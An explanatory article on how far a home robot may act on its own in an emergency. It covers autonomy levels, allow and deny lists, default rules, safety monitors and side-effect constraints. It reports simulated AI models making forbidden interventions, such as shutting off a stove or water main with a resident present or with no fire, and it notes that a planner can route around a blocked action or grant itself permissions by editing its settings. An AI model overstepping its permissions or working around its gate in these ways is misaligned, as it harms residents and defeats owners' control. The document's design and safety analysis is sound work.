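# Allow lists, deny lists and waiting for instructions: how far a robot may act on its own in an emergency

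## What a robot can do when its instructions do not cover the situation

A robot works from instructions people gave it earlier, such as a program, a request from that morning, or a few standing rules about the house. In a factory cell, where the same parts arrive in the same order all day, these can cover nearly everything that happens. In homes and streets, things keep happening that the instructions do not cover. The robot can then wait for a person or act without instruction. The problem may get worse while it waits, but acting may cause something nobody wanted, which can be worse than the original problem. People who build and own robots therefore try to decide in advance how far a robot may act on its own. This is hardest for emergencies, because the time to ask a person runs out.

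### A pan smoking on the hob

Suppose a home robot is putting away laundry when its camera detects a pan of oil smoking on the hob. The owner is out and does not answer messages. The robot has instructions about laundry, dishes and the front door, but none about fire.

London Fire Brigade (2018) reported a similar case without a robot, a fire that destroyed the kitchen of a Haringey flat and probably began when a man left a pan of cooking oil unattended and then found himself locked out. The time available to act in such a case depends on the oil and the burner. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates homes with robots, networked devices and hazards that develop over time, using heating and ignition figures from published measurements. In the simulation, a pan of oil catches fire 170 seconds after the smoke alarm sounds. Switching off the burner before then lets the pan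 cool, but once the oil ignites, it keeps burning even with the burner off. *The Character of Residential Cooktop Fires* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that real fires from corn oil in a 26-centimetre pan produced flames up to 1.4 metres high, enough to set light to the cabinets that often hang above a cooker.

The robot could carry on with the laundry, which its instructions do not forbid, but the kitchen may be on fire within a few minutes.

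The robot could stop, which is usually the right response when its own motion is the danger, as with a mower. Stopping puts the robot in a safe state (one it can stay in without adding to the danger), but it does nothing about a danger that was already there, such as a hot burner.

The robot could call the owner and wait for her answer before acting, which is called deferral. If she picks up within ten seconds, this is probably the best choice, because she knows whether she left the pan on by mistake or her brother is cooking. In this case she does not pick up, and the oil keeps heating.

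The robot could act on its own, but some actions would help and others would make things worse. London Fire Brigade tells cooks to turn off the heat straight away when a pan starts to smoke, if they can do so safely. For a pan already alight, London Fire Brigade's *What to do if a pan catches fire?* mostly lists what not to do: tackle the fire, try to move the pan, or throw water on it, which could create a fireball. A robot that threw water because water generally puts out fires would do more damage than one that went on folding shirts. The robot might also misread the scene. If somebody is only searing a steak, switching off the hob spoils dinner and calling the fire brigade wastes a crew's time.

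The robot could also announce that it will switch off the hob in 30 seconds unless someone objects. This delays action by 30 seconds when time is short. It also treats silence as agreement, although the owner may not have seen the message because their phone is in a locker at the swimming pool.

None of these options is safe in every case, and ElMallah and colleagues found that AI models sometimes intervene when they should not and sometimes fail to intervene when they should. They had six vision-language models (AI models that process both pictures and text) control a simulated robot and a house full of connected devices, and ran each model twice through 20 tasks. Of the 240 runs, 122 failed. In 42 of the failures, the model did something the task forbade, such as interrupting a resident's cooking or calling emergency services for a pan that was only hot. In 16, it left out an intervention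 that the task required. Google's Gemma 4 31B made no forbidden intervention in these runs, but across all its tests in the main house it made only one of the 20 emergency calls required. The scoring counts a spoiled dinner and a missed emergency call as one failure each, so the figures measure how often each kind of error occurred but not how much harm it would do.

### Degrees of autonomy

There are several arrangements between a robot that waits for every order and one that consults nobody. The best-known way of laying them out is the scale of levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed for remote-controlled undersea vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. *Autonomy*, a reference page on human–robot interaction, lists ten levels. The right-hand column below applies them to the pan.

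| Level | What the machine does | With the smoking pan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything | The owner notices the smoke and turns the knob |
| 2 | Offers the complete set of options | The robot sends her everything it could do |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It offers "hob off" or "emergency call" |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It suggests "hob off"; she must do it herself |
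| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | It switches the hob off once she agrees |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | It switches the hob off after 30 seconds unless she refuses |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | It switches the hob off and sends her a message |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked | It tells her if she asks why dinner is cold |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to | She may never find out |
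| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It switches the hob off even if she has told it not to |

For emergencies, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. At both levels the robot proposes an action and the owner can stop it, so the result is the same as long as she answers promptly. If she does not answer, a level 5 robot does nothing and the pan burns, while a level 6 robot turns off the hob. However, the level 6 robot would also go ahead with anything else it had proposed, including carrying the pan out to the garden. Level 6 therefore works well only if the robot proposes a good action. The veto protects the owner only if the message reaches her and the window is long enough for a reply, but a longer window also delays the robot's response to the emergency.

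A robot can operate at different levels for different tasks. *Autonomy* notes that Miller and Parasuraman argued that such scales work best when applied to each subtask separately, and that a single level for a whole system is an average. A sensible home robot might operate at level 7 or higher when choosing a path around the furniture, level 6 when switching off a hob, and level 5 or lower when throwing away its owner's papers.

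The scale does not show which level to choose, and it was not meant in the original report as guidance for designers. In his later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan presents the levels as a reply to the popular notion of the time that a system was either automated or not. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that a single line running from human control to computer control suggests that more of one must mean less of the other. Shneiderman (2020) separates the two into independent dimensions and argues that designers should aim for a high degree of both. In the pan example, if the owner decided last month that the robot may always switch off an unattended hob, the robot can act tonight without any approval or veto and still be carrying out her decision.

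### Harm through inaction

The simplest way to limit a robot would be to forbid it to do harm. The most famous attempt at such a rule is the First Law of Robotics, from Isaac Asimov's stories, written from 1940 onwards. It forbids a robot to injure a human being and adds, as a correction, that a robot may not, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".

In one of the stories, described by Clarke (1993) in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, people had to work for short periods in relatively harmless gamma radiation, and the robots around them kept "rescuing" them. Officials therefore obtained robots whose law lacked the second clause, so they could not injure anyone but had no duty to prevent injury. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards a person because it knew it was quick and strong enough to catch the weight in time. Once the weight was falling, gravity would be doing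 the harm, and the robot would have no duty to catch it.

A robot whose rules are all prohibitions can obey them all by standing still. If a pan is smoking on the stove, standing still lets a fire start. Adding more prohibitions cannot solve this problem, because each one rules out an action, and the robot needs an action it is allowed to take.

Yet the full First Law was what made the robots in the story a nuisance. Most human activities carry some risk, so a robot that must prevent all harm has grounds to interfere in nearly all of them. Asimov seems to have noticed this. Clarke quotes a later novel in which harm through action generally outweighs harm through inaction, other things being roughly equal. This favours restraint, but it still leaves the robot to judge what is roughly equal, and its makers had hoped to avoid relying on that kind of judgment.

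A person told to do nothing until called would still react if the house caught fire, because people understand that an order to wait has limits. Clarke points out that a robot is likely to take the order more literally, and that Asimov does not appear to have explored whether his laws of robotics still apply to a robot while it waits. If they do not, a burglar could disable a robotic guard by telling it to wait. A home robot is in a similar position if it has asked its owner a question and may do nothing until she replies.

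Written limits therefore need to include permissions as well as prohibitions. An allow list sets out what a robot may do, or may change, without asking, and a deny list sets out what it may not. Older texts call them "whitelist" and "blacklist". The Register (2020) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre dropped those terms from its website that year to avoid linking white with good and black with bad.

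Some household robots already come with simple versions of such limits. NEO, a humanoid home robot from the American company 1X, starts out with cooking blocked, and owners can mark rooms that it must not enter, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. It cannot, for example, clean a bathroom that the owner has closed to it. By the same logic, a robot barred from the kitchen could not approach a burning hob. A 1X employee can take over by remote control for chores that NEO cannot do itself, but the owner has to schedule the session, as BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* also describes. Scheduled help is of little use when a pan overheats and the owner cannot be reached.

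### Complexity and urgency

A robot's instructions can be inadequate because a situation is too complex, too urgent, or both. It is too complex when the robot does not understand what is happening or what the people concerned would want, and too urgent when there is no time to ask.

An untidy dining table is complex but not urgent. *LUDIUS* (2026), a set of tests for robots in everyday dealings with people, includes the instruction "Take care of the dining table", which might mean clearing the dishes, moving the documents as well, or wiping the surface. The robot should ask which, and asking takes a few seconds of somebody's attention. The tests also require it to ask before doing anything hard to undo, such as throwing something away or changing a device setting. That is a good rule for the dining table, but applying it unchanged to the smoking pan could be a disaster, because the burner's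 heat is also a device setting and the robot would have to ask before turning it down.

A pan of overheating oil can be an urgent problem without being a complex one, once the robot has seen it clearly. If the camera shows oil smoking on a lit burner in an empty kitchen, and the robot can safely reach the knob, the fire brigade's advice fits the case exactly and the robot lacks only permission to follow it. The urgency depends on how quickly the owner can answer as well as on the state of the oil. If the robot has 170 seconds to act, it has time to ask an owner who replies in ten seconds, but not one who is on a long flight.

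A robot that has heard only a smoke alarm faces a situation that is both unclear and urgent. In ElMallah and colleagues' simulated kitchen, the alarm has four possible causes: a pan about to ignite, a pan already burning, a resident cooking, or a faulty sensor. Each calls for a different response. The robot has to look to find out which it is, but a fire may start or spread in the time that takes.

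The models often acted faster than they had to. Three of the six usually switched off the stove or the water main within one simulated second of the alarm, almost always before taking a picture. OpenAI's Astra, the top scorer, did so even with a resident standing at the stove, and recognised the person about 15 seconds later. The other three looked first and acted after a median of 17 to 25 seconds, well within the 170 seconds. These times exclude the models' own computing time, because the simulation paused while they worked. The slowest model's median computing time was 89 seconds, which would still fit but leave little time for an owner to reply. Looking did not always help either. Astra took a picture of a tipped-over watering can and still shut off the water main.

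Permission given in advance helps with urgency, because the robot no longer has to reach anyone before acting, but it does little for complexity. If an owner has put "switch off the hob" on the allow list, the robot can do so without calling her, but it still has to find out whether the smoke comes from forgotten oil or from a steak her brother is cooking.

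## Allow lists, deny lists and the actions on neither

An owner who puts "switch off the hob" on the allow list has settled only one action. A home robot can do thousands of other things, most of which she will never think of, so how it handles actions on neither list can matter more than anything on the lists.

### Definitions

Let *A* be the set of all actions the robot could carry out. The allow list is a subset *P* of permitted actions, and the deny list is a subset *F* of forbidden ones. The unlisted actions are those in neither subset, *U* = *A* − (*P* ∪ *F*).

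The default rule determines whether the robot refuses, proceeds or asks a person when an action is in *U*. Lecture slides from the Autonomous University of Barcelona (UAB) use the term "closed policy" for a system that refuses by default and "open policy" for one that proceeds.

An action can also be on both lists. If the owner allows "switch off appliances" and forbids "touch anything in the study", switching off the heater in the study is in both *P* and *F*, and the robot needs a rule for which list takes precedence. Usually the deny list does. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes this arrangement in software agents, which are AI programs that run commands on a computer for their users. The agent's software rejects anything on the deny list, then lets through anything else on the allow list, and sends the rest to the user or a second AI model for a decision.

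When the deny list wins, the two lists do different amounts of work depending on the default rule:

- If the robot refuses by default, it may do only what is in *P* − *F*. The deny list then serves only to cut exceptions out of what the allow list covers.
- If the robot proceeds by default, it may do everything in *A* − *F*. The allow list changes nothing, because the robot would have done those things anyway.
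- If the robot asks by default, it may do *P* − *F* at once and must never do *F*. Every entry on either list saves the owner a question.

Another possible rule is that the more specific entry takes priority. The owner could then put the study off limits and still permit "switch off the heater in the study". But the robot would still need a tie-breaker for entries that only partly overlap, such as "switch off appliances" and "touch anything in the study". The kettle is an appliance outside the study, and the books in the study are not appliances, so neither entry is a narrower version of the other.

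In *Building Safer Robots*, Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2012) describe a software safety layer they designed for home robots. When two rules conflict, the more severe one applies, so if one requires the wheels to slow down and another requires them to stop, the robot stops. It also stops if a new restriction contradicts one already in force, although the designers meant this as a fallback and tried to find such conflicts before the robot ran.

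Their safety layer is a gate, which is software between the planner that proposes actions and the motors that carry them out. The gate looks up each proposed action and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person.

### The smoking pan under three default rules

Suppose the laundry robot's owner has allowed "switch off appliances" and forbidden "open the front door". A fire blanket hangs on the kitchen wall, but she has never thought about whether the robot should use it.

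| Action | List | Refuse by default | Proceed by default | Ask by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the hob | Allow | Does it | Does it | Does it |
| Use the fire blanket | Neither | Leaves it on the wall | May use it | Calls the owner and waits |
| Open the front door | Deny | Leaves it shut | Leaves it shut | Leaves it shut |

While the oil is only smoking, the default rule makes no difference, because the robot may switch off the hob in every case. It has 170 seconds from the smoke alarm to do so.

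Once the oil is burning, switching off the hob is no longer enough, and the default rule for unlisted actions starts to matter. A robot that refuses by default can neither use the blanket nor phone the fire brigade, because the owner listed neither action. A robot that proceeds by default can do both. With the blanket, it might smother the flames, or it might knock the pan over and spread burning oil across the floor. The fire brigade's advice not to tackle a pan fire probably applies even more to a robot built to fold shirts.

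A robot that asks by default depends on being able to reach its owner by phone. If she is on a plane and can't answer, asking has the same result as refusing, unless she has set a deadline fallback, an action the robot takes if she hasn't answered by a set time.

The front door stays shut under all three rules, even with firefighters outside. A more permissive default would not change this, because opening the door is on the deny list. The robot would need an exception to that prohibition for emergencies.

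### Refusing by default

Saltzer and Schroeder give the classic argument for refusing actions on neither list in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial on security for shared computers. Their principle of "fail-safe defaults", which E. Glaser suggested in 1965, is to base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion. They argue that the designers of any large system will fail to think some things through, and that it is safer to deny access to those things by default.

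They also argue that mistakes are easier to notice in a system that grants permissions than in one that lists exclusions. An error in a system of permissions tends to refuse something that should have been allowed, so a user complains and somebody fixes it. With exclusions, an error tends to let through something that should have been blocked, and this can go unnoticed because nobody complains about having too much access.

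This applies well to most household chores. If the owner forgets to allow the robot to take out the recycling, she finds out on collection day and adds it to the list, but if she forgets to forbid it to let strangers in, she may not find out until it has let one in.

The argument carries over badly to emergencies because it assumes that a refusal does little harm and is soon noticed. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that ordinary use does not reveal unwanted access, because ordinary users do not try to get at what they should not. Ordinary use does not reveal a missing emergency permission either, because the robot has no occasion to use it. A robot could fold laundry for three years before a fire revealed that it may not phone the fire brigade. The owner could find the gap earlier by running a drill, in which she describes an emergency and the robot reports which actions its gate would block.

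A robot that refuses by default is generally useless in situations the list's author did not anticipate. Woodman and colleagues accepted this drawback. Their robot stops after any error, failure or unanticipated event until somebody resolves the problem, and they acknowledge that this can interfere with its task. Their main concern was a robot that might run into people or drop things on them, and stopping is usually a good response to that danger.

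The 1975 tutorial also sets out the related principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user works with the smallest set of permissions that the job requires. This is still standard advice. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes least-privilege permissions among the basic components of an AI agent, for its commands to robots as well as to software. But applying the principle requires knowing what the job is. A robot that only does laundry needs no access to the hob, but if its job includes keeping the house from burning down while the owner is out, it needs many more permissions, most of which will go unused.

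### Proceeding by default

The case for proceeding is that nobody can foresee every useful action, while people may be able to name the few that would be terrible. A robot with a short deny list can phone the fire brigade, move the tea towel away from the burner or wake a sleeping guest, even if nobody thought of these actions beforehand. The deny list is also quicker to write and check than an allow list.

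The weakness is that a robot can usually reach the same result by several actions. Suppose the deny list contains "open the front door". The robot could still press the button on the smart lock, ask the voice assistant to unlock the door, or pass the key through the letterbox to the person outside. This can happen without malice, because if the robot's task is "let the plumber in" and the gate blocks one way of doing it, a capable planner will look for another.

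Chen and Lin found that most deny lists people write for software agents let through some of what they were meant to block. Schneider had warned in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a rule against sending messages works only if its writer has identified every way a program can send one, and that some of these ways may be very obscure. An owner can partly avoid this problem by forbidding the result, such as the door being unlocked, rather than each way of causing it, but the robot then has to predict the results of its actions.

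The default rule can also differ by kind of action. The robot could proceed with unlisted actions that it can easily undo, such as moving a chair, and refuse or ask about those it cannot, such as burning a letter. This seems better than a single default, but someone still has to sort actions into the two groups, and the right group can depend on the circumstances. Using a fire blanket, for example, is easy to undo if the pan is cold but hard to undo if the robot tips the pan over.

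### Thousands of entries

Both lists grow quickly if the author tries to be precise. A robot that can do 25 things to 40 kinds of object in 10 rooms has 25 × 40 × 10 = 10,000 possible actions. At five seconds each, the owner would need nearly 14 hours to decide on them all. Many of the combinations make no sense, such as ironing a fridge, but somebody has to go through the list to rule them out.

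If she gives up after allowing 300 actions and forbidding 200 others, 9,500 remain unlisted. The default rule, which she chose with one click, then applies to 95% of what the robot could do.

People who write these lists therefore use categories. If 12 of the 40 kinds of object are appliances, the single entry "switch off appliances" covers 12 × 10 = 120 of the 10,000 actions. But the robot must then decide what counts as an appliance. The owner was probably thinking of the hob, the iron and the television, but the entry could also cover the freezer, the pump in the fish tank and the machine that helps her brother breathe at night. She can add these to the deny list as exceptions, but only if she thinks of them, so the category saves less work than intended. According to the UAB slides, mixing positive and negative permissions can be tricky.

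Companies and public offices have the same trouble. De Capitani di Vimercati, Foresti and colleagues, writing about access to computer systems, say that a major difficulty is translating complex and sometimes ambiguous real-world policies into exact rules that a computer can enforce. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that people will make errors if they have to translate what they want into a very different language, so the settings should match the way users already think about protection. An owner thinks "don't let it burn the house down", which is hard to express as a set of actions, objects and rooms.

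### Conditions

Many actions are acceptable only at certain times, so a simple yes or no isn't enough. A conditional entry permits an action only while certain facts hold. In Woodman and colleagues' safety layer, a typical entry checks what state the robot is in, whether a sensor reading is within set bounds, and how confident the software is in that reading. The motors may run if every check succeeds, and otherwise the layer restricts them.

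Some entries come directly from industrial safety standards. One limits the tip of the robot's arm to 250 millimetres per second in reduced-speed mode and requires the software to be at least 60% confident in the speed measurement. Another requires the distance between the robot and a person to be greater than the robot's speed multiplied by its stopping time, plus a fixed minimum distance.

The required confidence depends on how bad a mistake would be. Woodman and colleagues give each hazard a severity *s* and a risk *r*, where *r* is the largest of the risks to people, movable objects and fixed objects. An entry that permits motion requires a confidence of at least *s* × *r* or 0.5, whichever is higher. An entry that restricts motion takes effect once confidence reaches 1 − *s* × *r*. In their example, a robot carrying an object near a person has *s* = 1.5 and *r* = 0.5, so it must slow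 down once it is 25% confident that a person is there (1 − 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). If a permission would require a confidence of 1, the designers have to change the robot instead.

The formula sensibly makes the robot more cautious where errors would do more harm, but its numbers come from the designers' judgement about a small set of hazards. It could also take away the robot's permission to deal with the pan as the situation gets worse. Suppose the owner permits "switch off the hob if nobody is cooking", and the robot must be 75% confident that the kitchen is empty. Smoke makes it harder for a camera to see people, so the robot's confidence could drop below 75% as the smoke thickens.

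### Sequences

Even with good conditions, a list of single actions cannot deal with actions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, a robot might be allowed to fill a jug at the tap, carry it into the kitchen and pour it out, because it waters the plants on the windowsill every day. If a pan of oil is burning in the kitchen, the same three actions could produce a fireball.

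The owner could try to list forbidden combinations, but 10,000 actions make 100 million ordered pairs, and pairs would not be enough, since the jug example takes three steps. Schneider's solution is a monitor with a memory. In his example, a program may read files and send messages, but may not send a message after reading a file, because it could leak the file's contents. The monitor starts in the state "no file read", which allows every action. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the state "file read", which allows every action except sending. However long the program runs, the monitor stores only whether it has read a file.

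The same method works for the jug. Once the robot has seen smoke or flames from a pan, the gate blocks it from bringing water near the hob until a person resets the rule. At other times, the robot can still water the plants. Woodman and colleagues used a similar memory for people: after the robot detects someone, other rules can treat the person as present, even if the sensors no longer detect them, until a timer clears the memory.

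This handles only dangerous sequences that somebody has thought of. A refuse-by-default rule blocks an unforeseen single action but allows an unforeseen sequence of permitted actions.

### Why a list cannot make a robot act

A gate that can only allow or block actions cannot make the robot rescue anyone. Schneider showed that software monitors of this kind can enforce only rules of the form "this bad thing never happens", where every violation occurs at a definite moment and nothing done afterwards can repair it. Computer scientists call these rules safety properties, a confusing name here because a robot can satisfy many of them while standing still in a burning kitchen.

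In Schneider's example, once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except deliver the service. A monitor can enforce this by blocking every other action, but the seller can also comply by doing nothing, which leaves the customer without the service. Suppose the owner's equivalent rule is that, after a smoke alarm, her robot may do nothing except switch off the hob. The gate will block the laundry and the dusting, but if the planner does not propose switching off the hob, the robot will do nothing and still comply with the rule.

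She could write "switch off the hob" as a duty instead, but a gate would have no moment at which to enforce it, because however long the robot has waited, it could still comply in the next second. With a deadline of 170 seconds, the robot has definitely broken the rule if it hasn't switched off the hob by then. The gate still cannot prevent the violation, because blocking more actions does not switch off the hob or stop time passing.

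*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes this last point precise by separating events a monitor can prevent from events it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. In the paper's examples, a monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failed attempt", because it can block the login, but not "deliver within three time units of a request", because the violation happens when the clock ticks and the monitor cannot stop the clock. For the robot, a gate can enforce "light no burner for three minutes after a smoke alarm" but not "switch off the burner within three minutes of a smoke alarm".

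A more powerful monitor can solve part of this problem. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors that can insert actions as well as suppress a program's actions, and proved that such monitors can enforce some policies that a monitor limited to stopping the program cannot. A gate of this kind could itself send the "off" command to the hob if the planner had not done so after two minutes.

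They also require that a monitor leave alone any behaviour that already complies with the rules. In the kitchen, the gate should not switch off the hob while the owner's brother is cooking properly. To tell when that is the case, it has to recognise the situation about as well as the planner does. Ligatti and colleagues also note that a monitor may be unable to insert an action in the time available. For example, a gate that cannot control the hob by radio would have to move the robot's arm to the knob.

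An entry on the allow list therefore permits the robot to attempt a rescue but doesn't prompt it to start one. The owner also needs to give it a task, such as "if a pan is smoking and nobody is cooking, switch off the hob".

### What owners can set

The settings on current home robots, such as the closed rooms on 1X's NEO, are much simpler than any of this. 1X also promised that NEO could blur the faces of people around it.

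Several of NEO's settings apply to the 1X employees who can operate it remotely. Robots in Life's *1X NEO by 1X Technologies*, a catalogue entry, says that operators need the owner's explicit approval each time they connect. Owners can also close rooms to operators, restrict when they can connect, and mask private conversations. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes a list of harder tasks that the owner wants operators to do, which works much like an allow list for the operators.

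These settings mainly protect privacy, which is a reasonable priority for a machine with cameras that strangers can look through. They help less in emergencies, because someone has to reach the owner to schedule or approve each session. She might well want to give standing approval for sessions when a smoke alarm goes off.

Owners also need to know what the robot can do before they can sensibly decide what to allow or forbid. OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* reported that 1X had not yet specified which functions would work autonomously at launch and which might need human help. An owner who allows "load the dishwasher" therefore does not know whether the robot will be acting on its own or a person will be controlling it remotely.

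### Approving without reading

Asking the owner by default about actions on neither list is a compromise that can keep the robot useful and leave her in control. Saltzer and Schroeder call a rule that people must follow before they get access a "prescript", and it gives somebody an opportunity to judge whether the access is needed. The robot's question gives its owner the same opportunity, but she may not use it.

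Chen and Lin cite figures showing that users of software agents accept 93% of approval requests. They attribute this to approval fatigue, in which people who face repeated requests start agreeing without thinking, so asking becomes little different from proceeding by default.

The figure fits that explanation but does not prove it. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a user who read every one carefully would also accept 93%. To measure fatigue, we would need to know how many of the harmful requests people approve, and whether that number rises as they see more requests. The figure also comes from people at computers, who may behave differently when a robot asks to throw something away in front of them.

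Still, it would be unwise to rely on an owner who gets 40 questions a day, because she could miss an urgent request, such as one to throw a fire blanket over a burning pan, among the routine ones. A robot that asks by default needs lists long enough to make questions rare, and it should ask only when her answer could change what happens.

### Whose list wins

The owner sets some of the robot's rules, the maker builds in limits, and the law adds others. De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues note that access rules in organisations likewise come from laws, practices and internal regulations, and that a security policy has to include all of them.

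Prohibitions are easy to combine because the robot can obey all of them at once. The full deny list is the union of the three lists: *F* = *F*(law) ∪ *F*(maker) ∪ *F*(owner). Schneider showed that this works for monitors in general, since adding a prohibition never causes a violation of another one. A city can even add a prohibition for a few hours, such as an emergency geofence that keeps robotaxis out of an area. But Schneider also points to the extreme case, in which the combined rules forbid everything. Everyone who writes the rules has a reason to add prohibitions. A maker, for example, may get sued over what its robot did and is less likely to hear about what it failed to do. The resulting robot may be able to do very little in an emergency.

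The owner should be able to permit only what the law and the maker have left open. If she could override their limits, she could raise the robot's maximum arm speed to get the washing-up done faster, and her guests would lose the protection that limit gave them.

The hard cases arise when one author permits or requires what another forbids. If the maker wants its operators to be able to look around the house but the owner has put the bedroom off limits, the owner should win, because the prohibition protects her and she has to live there. If she has forbidden the robot to open the front door and firefighters need to get in, the law should probably win, since the fire also threatens the neighbours, who had no say in her list. So a fixed order of law, then maker, then owner works as long as those lower in the order only add restrictions, but it needs exceptions where a restriction puts other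 people in danger.

One practical answer is to attach to each entry a note of who may change it. Saltzer and Schroeder call this "self control", in contrast to "hierarchical control", where a separate authorisation governs each one. For the laundry robot, the entries might look like this:

| Entry | Author | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the arm below 250 mm per second in reduced-speed mode | Maker, following a standard | Maker only |
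| Do not cook | Maker | Owner |
| Stay out of the study | Owner | Owner |
| Do not open the front door | Owner | Owner, or the fire service during a fire |

Saltzer and Schroeder observe that to find out whether a person could ever open a certain file, one must check whether she has access now, whether she can change who has access, and whether she can change who may change it. The same checks are needed to find out whether a robot could ever open the front door. If "update the household settings" is on its allow list, the robot can give itself permission to do almost anything, so changing the lists belongs on the deny list.

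Even a change by the right person can cause trouble at the wrong moment. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an owner who withdraws access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting the user off at once may disrupt important work. If the robot is carrying a hot pan across the kitchen when its owner forbids it to carry pans, it should put the pan down somewhere safe before it obeys.

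## Listing permitted effects and asking to extend the list

An owner cares less about how her robot moves than about what its movements do to her house. A robot can set a cup down by opening its gripper over a table, but the same movement a step too early breaks the cup. Christopher Geib describes this problem in *CLiFF Notes*, a collection of research summaries from the University of Pennsylvania. Planning programs had a single "release" action for stacking objects, and many did not distinguish the action from its effect, although the object might end up stacked or broken on the floor. An allow list that includes "open the gripper" therefore permits the robot both to set the cup down and to break it.

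Theorists therefore began to list changes in the world instead of actions. For example, one rule against leaving the front door unlocked can replace a separate rule for each way of unlocking it. This shortens the lists, but the robot must predict what its actions will change.

### What a robot may disturb and what it must put back

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, tried to turn Asimov's law into constraints that a planning program could check. In one of their examples, a robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In another, a program told to free up disk space deletes irreplaceable files. Both carried out their orders, but no one had told them what to leave alone.

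Their first constraint, *dont-disturb*(*C*), protects a condition *C*, such as "this file has a copy on tape". If *C* is true of something in the initial state *W*₀, it must stay true in every later state *W*₁, …, *W*ₙ of the plan. The second, *restore*(*C*), requires this only in the final state *W*ₙ, so the robot may open a drawer as long as it closes it afterwards. A person's orders override *restore* constraints but not *dont-disturb* constraints. A robot would therefore refuse to fetch a book if it had to break a vase to do so, but it would fetch the book even if it had to leave a drawer open.

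A *dont-disturb* constraint forbids only new violations. If the owner wants the study door shut but it is already open when she gives the robot a task, the robot need not shut it. A robot that changes nothing therefore satisfies every *dont-disturb* constraint, so these constraints can never contradict each other.

Before adding an action to its plan, the program checks each of the action's effects against each constraint. If an effect violates a constraint, the program can look for a way to make the effect harmless, or drop the action and try another. In the disk example, it can copy the file to tape and then delete it. A kitchen robot that must not put a hot pan on a bare worktop could put down a trivet first.

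These constraints are a deny list of changes, so the robot may change anything the owner forgot to mention. Weld and Etzioni also assumed that the robot knows the initial state completely, can predict every action exactly and is the only cause of change. They acknowledged that these assumptions don't hold in real environments. The last assumption matters most for a kitchen fire, which can spread on its own.

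### Free, locked and unknown features

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, reversed the default. They describe the world by its features, such as whether a door is open, where a box stands or whether a carpet is clean. The robot sorts these into three groups:

- *Free* features, which it knows it may change.
- *Locked* features, which it knows it must not change.
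- *Unknown* features, about which the owner has not told it anything.

The robot treats unknown features as locked, meaning it may not change them, until the owner says otherwise. In effect, it has an allow list of changes and can ask the owner to extend it. Zhang and colleagues expect the list to have gaps because owners lack time and foresight, and may assume the robot has common sense that it lacks. An owner might forbid the robot to knock over a priceless vase but never mention that an open door lets the cat out.

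In their main example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another part of a building as quickly as it safely can. It knows that it may change its own position and the switch. It does not know whether it may dirty the carpet, move any of three boxes, or open or close any of three doors. Door 1 is already open. The useful routes, from fastest to slowest, are:

1. Cross the carpet, which makes it dirty.
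2. Go through door 1, move box 1 and open door 2.
3. Go through door 1, move box 2 and open door 2.
4. Go through door 1, walk around all the boxes and open door 2.

Every route changes something unknown, so the robot cannot take any of them without asking.

To find the best plan it may follow, the robot solves a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum subject to constraints. Let *r*(*s*, *a*) be the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and let *x*(*s*, *a*) be the number of times the robot expects to do so, with later steps counted for less according to a discount factor *γ*. The robot chooses *x* to maximise the sum of *x*(*s*, *a*) · *r*(*s*, *a*) over all states and actions, subject to two constraints:

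- For every state *s*′, Σ *x*(*s*′, *a*′) = *γ* Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) · *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) + *δ*(*s*′, *s*₀). The first sum runs over actions and the second over states and actions. *T* is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′, and *δ* is 1 for the starting state *s*₀ and 0 for the rest.
- *x*(*s*, *a*) = 0 for every action in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value.

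Under the first constraint, the robot can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from another state. The second is the safety constraint, which no reward can outweigh. If the owner says the carpet may get dirty, the robot drops the constraint for the carpet and solves the program again.

### Which questions are worth asking

The robot could ask about all seven unknown features, but three of the answers would not affect its route. Door 1 is already open, and the best route never involves box 3 or door 3, whatever the owner says about the other features. A feature is *relevant* only if the robot would change it under some possible set of answers. Zhang and colleagues call the best plan under a given set of answers a *dominating policy* (a policy is a rule for what to do in each state). Here the dominating policies are the four routes above, and the relevant features are the carpet,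 boxes 1 and 2, and door 2.

Each of these four features may turn out to be free or locked, which gives 2⁴ = 16 subsets that the owner might want locked. The robot can work out the best route for all 16 by solving the linear program only five times:

| Locked features | Best remaining route | Other subsets this settles |
|---|---|---|
| None | Across the carpet | 7 that leave the carpet free |
| Carpet | Move box 1, open door 2 | 1 (carpet and box 2) |
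| Carpet, box 1 | Move box 2, open door 2 | 0 |
| Carpet, door 2 | None | 3 that also lock both |
| Carpet, boxes 1 and 2 | Around the boxes, open door 2 | 0 |

As the first row shows, if the robot may cross the carpet, it will do so whether or not the boxes and door 2 are locked. That settles seven other subsets. Altogether, the robot can skip 11 of the 16.

The saving depends on the layout. In another of the paper's examples, the algorithm has to compute policies for half of the subsets. In the worst case, the work doubles with each additional relevant feature, which could be a problem in a cluttered house.

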